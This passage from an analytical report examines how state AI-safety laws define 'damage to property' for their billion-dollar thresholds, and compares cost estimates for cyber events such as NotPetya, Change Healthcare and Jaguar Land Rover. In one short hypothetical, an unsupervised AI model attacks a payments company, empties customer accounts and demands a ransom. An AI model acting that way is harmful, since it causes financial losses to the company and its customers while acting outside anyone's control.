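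The U.S. Supreme Court discussed these definitions in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The court held that he had not broken the law's ban on exceeding authorised access, because he was entitled to obtain the information, even though he misused it. In its reasoning, though not its holding, the majority observed that both definitions focus on technological harms such as corrupted files and fit poorly with the misuse of information. This suggests that the value of a copied secret is probably neither damage nor loss under the federal law.

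The comparison mostly favours a narrow reading of the AI laws. Congress needed an express definition to include response costs and lost revenue in "loss". The state legislatures, also writing about cyberattacks, could have borrowed that definition but did not. They wrote "loss of" property, which is harder to read broadly than "loss" alone. A lawyer for the state could argue that anyone familiar with hacking law would expect these costs to count, though a court would then have to add words that the legislature left out.

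### Losses to other firms, and legal costs

Whether customers' and suppliers' losses count as damage to property depends on how the harm reaches them. In the hypothetical payroll-software attack, each of the 4,000 firms suffers damage to its own property, so its repair costs should count, and its lost income should count if any other direct victim's would. If the attack only shut down the payroll company, its 4,000 customers would lose time and income without damage to their own systems. The total cost might be similar, but much less of it would be damage to property.

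Legal costs fit the phrase even less well. If lawyers' fees and regulators' fines counted as loss of property because money is property, every expense would count. Including settlements also risks counting the same loss twice. If a thief takes $10,000 from a customer and the bank repays it, the total loss is $10,000, but it may appear in both the customer's theft report and the bank's accounts.

### The equity exclusion

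A listed company's market value can fall by billions of dollars within hours of news about an attack. Without the exclusion, a modest intrusion at a very large company could pass the threshold because of the fall in share price alone. Including that fall would also count some losses twice, because share prices drop when investors expect lower profits.

New York's amended law, *A. 9449*, gives the exclusion its own section. Illinois's SB 315 puts it among the civil penalties, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, puts it in the definition of property. The placement probably doesn't change the result.

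The exclusion is narrow because it covers only the "loss of value" of equity. If a model stole shares from their owner's account, the owner would lose the shares themselves, and that loss should count. The laws don't define equity, but a company's bonds are debt, and most cryptocurrency tokens give no ownership of a company. The exclusion therefore doesn't cover a fall in the price of either after an attack, and a court would have to decide whether a lower market price is "damage to" the bond or token.

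### The narrow and the broad reading

On the narrow reading, the total includes property that the attacker took or damaged and the cost of restoring it. The best argument for this reading is that "damage to" and "loss of" both attach to the word "property", so a loss counts only if identifiable property is lost or damaged. A sale that never happened would not count, because it was never anyone's property. The history also gives this reading some support, since SB 1047 used "damage" alone and the later laws tied it to property.

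The broad reading counts every financial loss that follows from the attack, except a fall in the value of equity. The best argument for it is that legislators excluded that fall even though the owner still has the shares. They must have thought that such a loss might otherwise count, and by excluding one kind of financial loss, they arguably left the others in. California's Civil Code also lists the goodwill of a business among the things a person can own, so the loss of customers after an attack may be damage to intangible property.

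Against the first point, a share is itself property. The exclusion shows that a fall in the value of someone's property may count, but a lost sale does not reduce the value of anything the firm already owned. Goodwill is a better basis for counting lost income, although it would more naturally cover customers who leave permanently than orders missed during a five-week shutdown.

Under SB 53's liberal-construction clause, courts interpret the act in light of its purposes. The findings give transparency and timely incident reporting as purposes, and counting more kinds of loss would produce more reports. The clause could therefore decide a close question, such as whether the victim's own lost income counts. It is less likely to bring in legal fees, because even a liberal reading must fit the words of the statute. SB 1047 had the same clause. Illinois copied SB 53's definition without the clause,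 and New York seems to have done the same, so the identical phrase could have a broader meaning in California.

A middle reading adds the direct victim's response costs and lost income but leaves out legal costs and the losses of firms whose own property was unharmed. This seems the most defensible of the three because it follows the usual way of measuring harm to property and has roughly the same limit as the economic-loss rule. But the laws don't mention lost income, and a court could reasonably choose the narrow reading.

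### A $2 billion attack under each reading

Suppose an unsupervised model attacks a payments company, empties some of its customers' accounts, encrypts the company's systems and demands a ransom. The company is offline for three weeks, and news reports put the cost at $2 billion. The amounts in the table are invented. They don't overlap, except that the loss in share value partly reflects the company's other losses.

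| Part of the loss | Reported cost | Narrow reading | Middle reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen customer funds | $150 million | $150 million | $150 million | $150 million |
| Ransom | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Restoring data and systems | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Investigation and emergency work | $100 million | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
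| The company's lost income | $600 million | $0 | $600 million | $600 million |
| Income lost by shops and suppliers | $400 million | $0 | $0 | $400 million |
| Legal costs and fines | $100 million | $0 | $0 | $100 million |
| Fall in share value | $400 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $2 billion | $400 million | $1.1 billion | $1.6 billion |

The attack passes the $1 billion threshold on the broad reading and falls far short on the narrow one, which counts only a fifth of the reported cost. On the middle reading the total is $1.1 billion, so whether the attack qualifies depends on how accountants estimate the lost income. If they put it at $450 million instead of $600 million, the total drops to $950 million, below the threshold.

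The attack is clearly a single incident, but most of its cost may not be damage to property, so a test that requires both could miss it. The same test could miss the year-long fraud because its losses, though all property, may not come from a single incident.

A developer has to decide what counts as damage to property before any court has ruled on the question. SB 53 doesn't expressly require large developers to disclose which kinds of loss they count, and its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances. A developer could therefore count only stolen and damaged property, conclude that its model poses no billion-dollar risk, and have a credible defence if the Attorney General later preferred a broader reading.

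## What large cyber events cost, and how the figures were made

Real attacks seldom come with a clear breakdown of losses, so analysts have to estimate the total. They can add up the losses victims report in their financial accounts, model the income victims lost while their systems were down, or multiply an average cost from past cases by the number of victims. These methods can give estimates billions of dollars apart for the same event.

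Most of the figures below are economic losses, meaning the whole financial cost of an event, insured or not. Insured losses, the part that insurers pay, are usually much smaller. The AI laws don't mention insurance, so economic losses are closer to what their thresholds measure. These events are evidence of how large cyber losses can be and how people measure them, whether or not AI played a part.

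### NotPetya and the $10 billion figure

In June 2017, Russian military hackers used the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax and accounting program, to send the NotPetya malware to the program's users. The malware then spread through their networks using stolen passwords and a Windows flaw that many firms had not yet patched. A multinational with one infected computer in Ukraine could lose its systems on several continents within hours. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not restore the files.

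In February 2018, the White House blamed Russia for NotPetya and said the attack had caused "billions of dollars in damage" (Insurance Journal, 2018). The widely quoted figure of $10 billion came six months later, when Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired that a government assessment had put the total above that sum. The government did not publish its calculations with the figure, so outsiders can't tell which losses it counted.

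The companies' own figures are easier to trace. The shipping company Maersk lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). FedEx put the cost to its European subsidiary, TNT Express, at about $400 million. The usual figures are $870 million for the drug maker Merck and $188 million for the food company Mondelez. These four losses total about $1.76 billion, or 18% of the $10 billion. Adding the building-materials firm Saint-Gobain ($384 million) and the consumer-goods firm Reckitt Benckiser ($129 million) raises the share to 23%.

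The official figure could still be right even though three-quarters of it is unaccounted for, because most of the other victims had no duty to publish their losses. But it is hard to reconcile with a well-known estimate from the security firm ESET, which Axios also cites, that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. If both numbers were right, the rest of the world would have lost about $2 billion, but the six companies alone lost more than that, mostly outside Ukraine. ESET's 80% probably describes infections, because the firm sells antivirus software and can count infected machines much more easily than it can measure financial losses.

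Four companies' losses already exceed $1 billion, so the dispute about the total hardly matters for a threshold of that size. It matters more which losses the companies counted. Merck's annual report for 2017 gave about $260 million of lost sales and $285 million of manufacturing and recovery costs, net of some insurance payments. Adding the two numbers overstates the loss, because a company saves some costs on goods it doesn't make or ship, so its lost profit is smaller than its lost sales. If "damage to property" is read narrowly to exclude lost income, it isn't clear that the published figures reach $1 billion.

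### What Merck had to prove

Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its property insurers, but press accounts usually give $870 million. Whether Merck's loss alone exceeded $1 billion therefore depends on which figure one uses.

The insurers mainly argued that the Russian military had carried out the attack, so their policies' exclusion for loss from "hostile or warlike action" applied. A New Jersey trial court ruled for Merck, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023, holding that the exclusion required some kind of military action. Merck settled with the remaining insurers for an undisclosed amount in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

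Merck settled six and a half years after the attack, and no court ruled on whether $1.4 billion was the right sum. Merck had strong reasons to document its losses, and its insurance policies expressly covered corrupted data and software. A state trying to show that a loss passed $1 billion would have no such policies to rely on, and it would need the same kind of records from firms with nothing to gain by sharing them. In a case like NotPetya, it would need them from hundreds of firms.

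### WannaCry and the MOVEit thefts

WannaCry, a worm that locked files for ransom, spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries in May 2017. Within a week, before most victims could have known their own costs, the risk-modelling firm Cyence used a model to forecast that economic losses could reach $4 billion.

The most careful public figure for the cost of WannaCry covers only the health service in England. In October 2018, 17 months after the attack, the British health department put the cost at £92 million. About £19 million of that was the value of lost patient care, and nearly all the rest was IT work, most of it after the attack. Most large cyber events cost more in lost output than in repairs. This case may differ partly because a public hospital has no sales to lose. The department estimated much of the sum from general assumptions, because hospitals had not recorded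 what they spent.

The MOVEit case shows how much a cost estimate depends on the method used. MOVEit is a program for sending large files between organisations. In May 2023 a criminal gang used one flaw in it to copy users' data, then threatened to publish the data. The thefts hit over 2,000 organisations and took personal details of roughly 64 million people, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber Monitoring Centre develops hurricane scale to count cost of cyber attacks*.

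Multiplying the number of people affected by an average cost per stolen record is a common way to estimate a breach's cost, but it probably gives much too high a figure for a theft as large as MOVEit. IBM's yearly survey of data breaches gave an average of $165 per record in 2023, which would put MOVEit's cost at about $10.6 billion. That average comes from breaches of roughly 100,000 records or fewer, and much of the cost of a breach, such as hiring investigators, doesn't grow with each extra record.

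The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre reached nearly the opposite result when it assessed the attack's effect on British businesses. In a 2024 trial assessment, it rated the economic impact on the country as "close to negligible", Computer Weekly reports. The gap is too wide to be explained mainly by the different territories the two results cover. The gang copied files and left the victims' systems running, so few firms lost income. The centre also leaves out fines, legal liability and harm to individuals, which are the main costs of a data theft.

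MOVEit is the closest real case to the problem of losses spread across many victims. One gang used one flaw, which suggests a single incident, but it took data from each victim separately. Either way, the AI laws might count almost none of the cost if copied data isn't "lost" property.

### Change Healthcare and CrowdStrike

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, processes medical bills for a large share of the country's hospitals, clinics and pharmacies. Ransomware shut it down on February 21, 2024. UnitedHealth's estimates then kept rising:

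| When UnitedHealth reported | Cost so far | Forecast for all of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | $872 million | $1.35 billion to $1.6 billion |
| July 2024 | About $2 billion | $2.3 billion to $2.45 billion |
| January 2025 | $3.1 billion | |

These figures come from UnitedHealth's accounts, so they are more reliable than a model's estimate, but they cover only one victim. The company classed about $2.2 billion as direct response costs, which included restoring the platform and some extra medical spending. The rest was its own lost business.

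The total leaves out the losses of hospitals and clinics that could not send out bills. These losses are hard to count because much of the money arrived late instead of disappearing. Leiserson (2025) notes in *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* that the federal health programmes made accelerated payments to doctors to ease cash-flow problems. A clinic that waits three months for $500,000 loses only the cost of borrowing in the meantime, unless the delay forces it to close or it never manages to file the claim. Adding up unpaid bills would therefore greatly overstate the loss.

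On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by sending its customers a faulty update. Five days later Parametrix, a firm that monitors cloud services, estimated that the outage had directly cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. It modelled how much each company depended on the software and what an outage would do to its revenue. Parametrix expected insurers to pay 10% to 20% of this loss, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. The estimated economic loss is more than five times the $1 billion threshold, but the estimated insured loss exceeds it only near the top of its range.

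Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights, later put its own loss at $500 million. If one airline lost that much, a total in the billions is plausible, though the exact figure of $5.4 billion still depends on assumptions about hundreds of other firms. An attacker who sent out a malicious update in the same way could cause a similar cascading loss and do much more damage to the machines themselves.

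### The Cyber Monitoring Centre's method

The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent non-profit set up by the insurance industry, grades serious cyber events in the UK from one to five, on a scale like the one used for hurricanes. This is the nearest thing to an official scale for such losses, though the government doesn't run it. According to Computer Weekly, the idea came from insurers' difficulty in deciding which attacks counted as cyber war. The founders concluded that the scale of an attack mattered more than which country was behind it. An insurer and a customer can agree in advance to accept the centre's grade in any later dispute about cover.

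Infosecurity Magazine's *New UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Introduces 'Richter Scale' for Cyber-Attacks* and Computer Weekly describe the process, which runs as follows.

1. The centre decides whether to assess the event. It takes on events that could cost more than £100 million and affect several organisations, if enough data exist, according to The Independent's *UK to get new cyber attack severity rating system*.
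2. Staff collect data. Besides press reports, they use polls of businesses, records of cancelled flights, data-centre outages and figures on postponed hospital treatment.
3. They build a financial model with an upper and a lower estimate, after talking to incident responders, lawyers and experts in the industries affected.
4. A technical committee challenges the model in a half-day workshop and agrees on a category. Its chair is Ciaran Martin, who founded the government's National Cyber Security Centre.
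5. The centre publishes the category and an explanation. It aims to do this within 30 days, although it did not commit to that for 2025.

The category depends on both the total loss and the number of organisations that lost at least £1,000. A category five event costs more than £5 billion and affects more than 136,000 organisations (IT Brew, 2025). An attack that ruins one company can therefore be in a different category from an outage that causes the same total loss through small losses at many companies.

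The centre counts business interruption, data restoration, incident response, extortion payments, transferred funds and the effects on other firms downstream. It leaves out fines, liability, apology payments and harm to individuals, because these costs are unknown in the first weeks and because many of them only move money from one party to another.

This list falls between the middle and broad readings of the AI laws. It includes the lost income of firms whose own systems were unharmed, which the middle reading leaves out, but not the legal costs that the broad reading would add. A bigger difference is that the centre's scale excludes losses to individuals. It would record no loss from the hypothetical year-long fraud, because none of the victims is an organisation. A state that used the scale to apply its AI law would therefore miss such frauds, which are already hard to count under the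 single-incident test.

### Marks & Spencer and Co-op

The centre's first full assessment, in June 2025, covered attacks on two British retailers. Marks & Spencer (M&S) had to stop selling online for several weeks, and Co-op shut down some of its systems. The centre treated the attacks as one event because the same attackers probably carried out both, the methods were similar, and the firms disclosed them within days of each other. Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event* adds that the centre left out an attack on Harrods, a third retailer, because it knew too little about the cause and impact.

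The centre estimated lost sales from consumer spending data. Average daily spending fell by 22% at M&S while its online shop was closed, and by 11% at Co-op in the first 30 days. The centre then added losses to suppliers and franchisees, and the costs of responding to the attack, restoring systems, legal work and notifying customers. Its total was £270 million to £440 million, which TechRadar's *M&S and Co-op hacks publicly defined as a single attack* converted to $363 million to $592 million. Even with the two attacks combined, the low end of that range is below the $500 million threshold in SB 1047 and the high end is above it.

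This figure measures what the retailers and their partners lost. The economy as a whole lost less, since many shoppers must have bought the same food and clothes elsewhere. The relevant amount under the AI laws seems to be the victims' loss, and the laws' definition doesn't subtract competitors' gains.

M&S's own figures are a check on the model. By June 10, 2025, M&S had said it expected the attack to cost up to £300 million, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Almost a year later, Marks & Spencer's *Full Year Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) recorded £131.3 million of incident-related costs and £100 million of insurance payouts. MarketBeat (2026) reports that the costs were for advisers and for staff to replace outsourced technology teams, and that the insurance covered lost profit.

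The same results allow a rough estimate of the whole loss. Adjusted profit fell by about £210 million, and would have fallen by about £310 million without the insurance money. Adjusted profit excludes the £131 million of incident costs, so adding them gives a total of roughly £440 million, or nearly $600 million. Insurance paid less than a quarter of that. The total assumes that the attack caused the whole fall in profit, which is unlikely. But it equals the top of the centre's range for both retailers combined, which suggests that the centre's early estimate was more likely too low than too high.

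In September 2025, five months after the attack on Co-op, press reports gave its cost as £206 million, but that was lost revenue. Co-op put the effect on its half-year profit at £80 million. Someone comparing the attack with a dollar threshold could reasonably use either figure, and the first is more than twice the second.

### Jaguar Land Rover

An attack at the end of August 2025 stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), Britain's largest car maker, for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025) estimated the loss at £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and found that the attack affected more than 5,000 British organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* converts the £1.9 billion to $2.55 billion.

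The model starts from the cars that JLR did not build. Production fell by nearly 5,000 vehicles a week, and the centre valued each week of complete shutdown at £108 million, including lost profit and the fixed costs, such as wages, that a factory has to pay even when it makes nothing. The centre then assumed that output would recover in a straight line from October 8 to early January 2026, followed by three months of extra production to catch up. It made similar calculations for JLR's suppliers and added the cost of rebuilding the computer systems.

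On these assumptions, JLR itself lost roughly £1.2 billion, or $1.7 billion, before counting anything it regained by catching up. Five weeks of shutdown cost £540 million. A steady recovery over the next 13 weeks would lose about as much output as another six and a half weeks of shutdown, or £700 million. Suppliers, dealers and other firms whose own computers still worked bore most of the remaining £700 million of the total.

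So JLR's own loss would exceed $1 billion if lost income counts as damage to property. But this depends heavily on the weekly figure used. According to Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'*, Reuters reported that analysts had put the loss at around £50 million a week. Over the same period, that rate gives about £575 million, or $770 million, which is below the threshold. The analysts may have counted only lost profit and left out fixed costs. A court would have to choose between these ways of measuring lost income, and the AI laws give no guidance on which to use.

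The attack would fall far short of the threshold if only the cost of restoring systems counted. JLR (2026) recorded cyber costs of £64 million for the last three months of 2025 and £196 million for the previous quarter, a total of about $350 million. Some of that may have paid for investigation and advice rather than repairs.

The company's accounts don show how much income it lost to the attack. JLR (2026) reported a profit before tax and exceptional items of £14 million for the year to March 2026, down from £2.5 billion. The fall is larger than the centre's entire estimate, but JLR also blamed American tariffs, a weak Chinese market and the planned end of older Jaguar models. Separating out the attack's effect would require an estimate of what JLR would have earned with those problems but no attack.

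The centre's estimate may be too low for other reasons. It covers only British operations, so it leaves out JLR's factories and suppliers abroad. Ilia Kolochenko, who runs the security company ImmuniWeb, told Infosecurity Magazine that £1.9 billion might be a small fraction of the true cost, because rivals could exploit stolen trade secrets for years. He offered no figure, and the centre had not found that anyone stole any, so his comment is a reason for caution about the total but not evidence of a larger one.

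The attackers broke into one company, and the harm reached the others through cancelled orders. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* quotes Will Mayes, the centre's chief executive, contrasting this with the usual picture of cyber risk spreading through shared software. For the AI laws, this means a cascading loss can easily be a single incident and still consist mostly of lost business at firms whose property was undamaged.

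### How long the figures took

Estimating the cost of an attack usually takes much longer than the 15 days or 72 hours that the state laws allow for incident reports.

| Estimate | How somebody made it | What it covers | Time from the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, $10 billion | Government assessment with no published workings | Economic loss worldwide | 14 months |
| NotPetya, Maersk's $300 million | Company's own estimate | One firm's economic loss | 7 weeks |
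| WannaCry, up to $4 billion | Model | Economic loss worldwide | Under a week |
| WannaCry, £92 million | Government estimate of lost care and IT costs | Economic loss to the health service in England | 17 months |
| MOVEit, close to negligible | Expert trial assessment | Economic loss in the UK | About a year |
| Change Healthcare, $3.1 billion | Company accounts | UnitedHealth's economic loss | 8 weeks for a first figure, 11 months for the full year |
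| CrowdStrike, $5.4 billion | Model of lost revenue | Economic loss of the largest American firms | 5 days |
| M&S and Co-op, £270 million to £440 million | Model from spending data | Economic loss in the UK | 8 weeks |
| JLR, £1.9 billion | Model of lost output | Economic loss in the UK | 7 weeks |

Only two of these estimates appeared within 15 days, and both came from models. The Change Healthcare accounts are more reliable, but nobody could have used them two weeks after the attack to tell that the cost would pass $1 billion.

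A developer isn't in breach just because a loss estimate takes a long time, since neither deadline runs from the date of the attack. But under New York's reasonable-belief test, a published estimate well above $1 billion could start the 72-hour deadline if the developer also knew that its model had contributed. An early modeled estimate of $700 million to $1.5 billion would leave much more room to dispute whether the deadline had started.

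The United States has no equivalent of the British centre. Leiserson, who argues for creating one, writes that there are almost no independent assessments of what cyber incidents cost. Victims and the firms that help them recover have the best data but little reason to share it, and companies that disclose costs differ in what they include. The British centre also has limited capacity, and completed only two assessments in 2025, according to RUSI's *Cyber Monitoring Centre*.

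The delay also makes it hard to judge the cost of the events of late 2026. Harding (2026), in *UK cyber chief warns 'upgrade your tech defences' after supermarket hacks*, reported on November 3 that Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, had urged firms to upgrade their defences and warned that AI was helping hostile states and criminals. One shop in Dublin had put up signs saying that some chilled and frozen food was unavailable. If an assessment took as long as the two in 2025, it would appear around the end of the year and cover only losses in the UK. A retailer with the same financial year as M&S would not publish full-year costs until May 2027.

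### Which events pass $500 million and $1 billion

The last table compares each event's total economic loss with the dollar thresholds, regardless of whether an AI model was involved. "Probably" means that the total depends on a single early loss model. MOVEit has no reliable worldwide total, and the available methods give estimates both above and below each threshold.

| Event | Over $500 million? | Over $1 billion? | One incident or many? | Mostly property or mostly lost business? |
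|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Yes | Yes | One release of malware, many victims | Mixed; no full breakdown |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Probably | Probably | One release of malware, many victims | Mostly IT work in the English health service; unknown elsewhere |
| MOVEit, 2023 | Unclear | Unclear | One flaw and one gang, thousands of separate thefts | Neither; mostly copied data and the cost of responding |
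| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Yes | Yes | One | Mostly response costs at UnitedHealth; late or lost income at clinics |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Yes | Yes | One faulty update, many victims | Lost business |
| M&S and Co-op, 2025 | Possibly | No | Two attacks, which the British centre counted as one | Lost business |
| JLR, 2025 | Yes | Yes | One | Lost business |

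## What loss statistics show about many small incidents

Few attacks cost $1 billion. Most victims of cybercrime are people who lose some of their savings, or firms that lose a few hundred thousand dollars. The single-incident test excludes these losses unless they count as parts of one incident. Police complaints, public records of corporate breaches and insurance claims give some idea of how much money is lost, but they count victims, firms and policies rather than criminal campaigns.

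### Complaints to the FBI

Americans can report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion of losses for 2025. Losses were 26% higher than in 2024 and about five times as high as in 2020. Fraud made up 85% of the total.

The average loss was $20,699 per complaint, but averages vary widely by type of crime. The last column below shows each category's losses divided by its number of complaints.

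| Category, 2025 | Complaints | Reported loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise (tricking a firm into paying a criminal) | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Fake technical support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| Personal data breach | 67,456 | $1.31 billion | $19,500 |
| Romance and similar confidence fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
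| Phishing (messages that pose as a real company) | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | $32 million | $9,000 |

The hypothetical year-long fraud took $20,000 from each of 60,000 people, which is close to the average loss per complaint. Its $1.2 billion total would be less than 6% of what Americans reported losing in 2025, so the example isn't far-fetched.

Cryptocurrency investment fraud alone cost $7.2 billion. Criminals befriend victims online, show them false profits on a fake trading site and keep whatever the victims deposit. According to the FBI, organised criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia run most of these schemes. If five groups had shared the money equally, each would have taken $1.44 billion, which is above the dollar threshold, but if fifty had, each would have taken $144 million. IC3 publishes losses by type of crime and not by offender, so the complaint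 totals don't show how many groups there were. Even if a law counted a whole scheme as one incident, police would have to establish which victims belonged to which scheme.

The figures are much less reliable for attacks on companies. IC3's ransomware total normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of outside help, and some firms report no loss. The FBI calls the result "artificially low". The total also excludes reports made directly to FBI field offices.

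The complaint data can also omit very large thefts. In February 2025 the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. Every category where that theft would naturally belong totals less than $1.5 billion, so the $20.877 billion almost certainly excludes it. The data are best read as a record of fraud against individuals and small businesses.

### Losses at firms

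Records of corporate incidents usually contain a few very large losses and many small ones. The mean loss can therefore be many times the median, the loss that half of the incidents exceed.

The RAND Corporation's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016), which covers research by Sasha Romanosky on American companies, puts the cost of a typical breach at about $200,000. Most breaches cost the company less than 0.4% of its yearly revenue. In an interview with NetDiligence (2015), which studies cyber insurance claims, Romanosky called the average "a very misleading figure". Breaches at Target, Sony and Home Depot had cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, while most firms lost very little.

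Newer data also show a wide gap between the median and mean loss. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) covers incidents from 2008 to 2024 and gives losses in 2024 dollars. For the decade from 2015 to 2024, the median loss was $603,000 and the mean was $14 million, 23 times as much. One incident in twenty cost more than $32 million. The study's widely repeated median of almost $3 million is the 2024 end of a rising trend line, not the median for the decade.

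Cyentia's figures come mainly from a commercial database, formerly called Advisen, which collects incidents from news reports, company filings, lawsuits and breach notices. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) used an earlier edition with 132,126 events. Only 3,792 of them, less than 3%, had both a loss figure and the company details needed for the analysis. The paper lists Romanosky's study among others that used the same database, so agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it looks.

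A loss is more likely to become public if it leads to a lawsuit or matters to shareholders. The 3% are therefore probably costlier than the rest, which would raise both the median and the mean. But Cyentia warns that public records often miss indirect costs, so the figure for any one incident may be too low.

Insurance claims include many incidents that never make the news. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* examined 69,683 American claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025, of which 38,181 had a recorded loss. The median loss was $83,000. The top 10% cost more than $920,000 and the top 2.5% more than $5 million. Verizon says the mean is in the seven figures but withheld the exact number so that nobody would quote it in place of the whole distribution.

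Verizon's data exclude claims on which the insurer paid nothing. Many of these were presumably small, so the true median is probably lower. The data also understate some of the largest losses, because a claim is capped at the policy's limit even when the loss is larger. Only about 0.7% of the claims reached that limit, but those claims matter most for a billion-dollar threshold. In attacks or failures that spread through shared software, the top 2.5% of claims exceeded $100 million, and Verizon notes that these amounts were policy limits, not the victims' full losses.

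Firm size explains much of the spread. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) found that 24% of claims from companies with at least $2 billion of revenue cost $5 million or more, compared with 0.7% of those from smaller companies. According to Carrier Management (2025), the large companies made 2% of the claims but accounted for over half of incident costs.

### How many typical incidents make $1 billion

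Dividing $1 billion by a typical loss shows roughly how far most incidents are from the threshold. IC3's annual totals don't provide a median, so the calculation for IC3 has to use the mean.

| Data | Typical loss | Number needed for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| FBI, complaints in 2025 | $20,699 (mean) | 48,300 |
| Verizon, claims by firms with revenue under $25 million | $38,000 (median) | 26,300 |
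| Verizon, all claims with a recorded loss | $83,000 (median) | 12,000 |
| RAND, breaches at American companies | $200,000 (median) | 5,000 |
| Cyentia Institute, public incidents, 2015 to 2024 | $603,000 (median) | 1,660 |
| Cyentia Institute, end of the trend line in 2024 | $2.9 million (median) | 345 |

The number of incidents needed to reach $1 billion in losses ranges from a few hundred to almost 50,000, mostly because the sources cover different victims. Cyentia counts about 3,000 publicly reported incidents a quarter. If each cost the ten-year median, their combined losses would pass $1 billion in about seven weeks.

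These counts assume that every incident costs the median amount, but real losses vary enormously. At Cyentia's mean of $14 million, 1,660 incidents would cost about $23 billion on average, and 71 would cost about $1 billion. A batch of 71 would usually cost less than that, and occasionally far more, because a few disasters raise the mean so much. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) gives a global mean of $4.99 million per breach. Treating that mean as the typical loss would put the cost of 200 breaches at about $1 billion, whereas 200 breaches at Verizon's median would cost under $17 million.

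### Why the totals can be too low or too high

Many victims never report a crime, so complaint totals understate losses. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, tried to correct for this and estimated that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, or $1,009 per household (beSpacific, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes*, 2026).

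That estimate builds on the IC3 data, so it isn't a separate measurement. It is 7.1 times the FBI's total, and the federation's figure for cryptocurrency losses, $80.7 billion, is also 7.1 times the matching IC3 figure. The federation seems to have multiplied everything by one factor, which assumes that victims report about one-seventh of the money lost to each type of crime. But someone who has lost $200,000 has more reason to contact the FBI than someone who has lost $200. If victims report large losses more often, a factor based on the share of victims who report will overstate total losses.

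Surveys can reach people who never complained, but their loss estimates can depend on very few answers, as Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research explain in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011). A survey estimates the national loss by adding up the answers and scaling the sum to the whole population. This works well for something like height, which varies little from person to person. Cyber losses fall on few people and vary enormously in size, so one or two respondents can supply most of the estimate. Florêncio and Herley found that this had happened in most of the surveys they examined.

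SiliconANGLE's *Good News on Security* (2012) repeats an example of a survey that asks 5,000 people about their losses and applies the answers to a population of 200 million. Each dollar a respondent claims counts 40,000 times, so one person who wrongly claims a $25,000 loss adds $1 billion to the national total, an amount equal to the dollar threshold. Honest mistakes don't cancel out either, because respondents can overstate a loss by any amount but can't report one below zero.

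A survey can also underestimate losses. If the few people with very large losses aren't in the sample, or refuse to answer, the estimate leaves out most of the money lost. Checking the largest reported losses would remove false ones, but it wouldn't find the victims the survey missed.

Surveys are more reliable for counting victims than for estimating losses, since each respondent can add only one victim to the count. This makes them useful outside the United States, where the FBI's complaint data offer little help. Ross Anderson and colleagues, in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), concluded from several such studies that about half of all property crime, by volume and by value, had moved online. Their Light Blue Touchpaper post, *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), adds that the surveys came from several countries. Large numbers of small online crimes evidently occur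 outside the United States too. If the finding about value depends on victims' own estimates of their losses, it is less certain than the finding about volume.

Totals also differ because they include different costs. In 2012 and again in 2019, Anderson and colleagues separated the direct cost to victims from indirect costs, such as lost trust in online shopping, and from defence costs, such as spam filters. Clayton (2019), a co-author, summarised the 2012 results per person. Tax and benefit fraud cost hundreds of dollars a year, older frauds that had moved online cost tens of dollars, and purely computer-based crime cost about 10 cents. Defence cost around $100. The 2019 results were much the same. *The Cost of Cybercrime* (Schneier, 2019) reports that the team again recommended spending less on antivirus software and firewalls and more on responding to crime.

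The cost of defence was therefore roughly a thousand times the direct cost of the newest crimes. For a country of 300 million people, defence comes to $30 billion a year. Hardly any of that could count toward the threshold in the AI laws, because people pay for antivirus software whether or not anyone attacks them, so the cost doesn't arise from an incident. A developer or regulator can learn very little about the amount of countable damage from an estimate of "the cost of cybercrime" that includes defence.

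### The share of loss that comes from the largest events

The important quantity for the single-incident test is the share of all losses that comes from incidents above $1 billion. Researchers often describe very large losses with a Pareto law, under which the chance that an incident costs more than some amount *x* is

(*m*/*x*)^*a*

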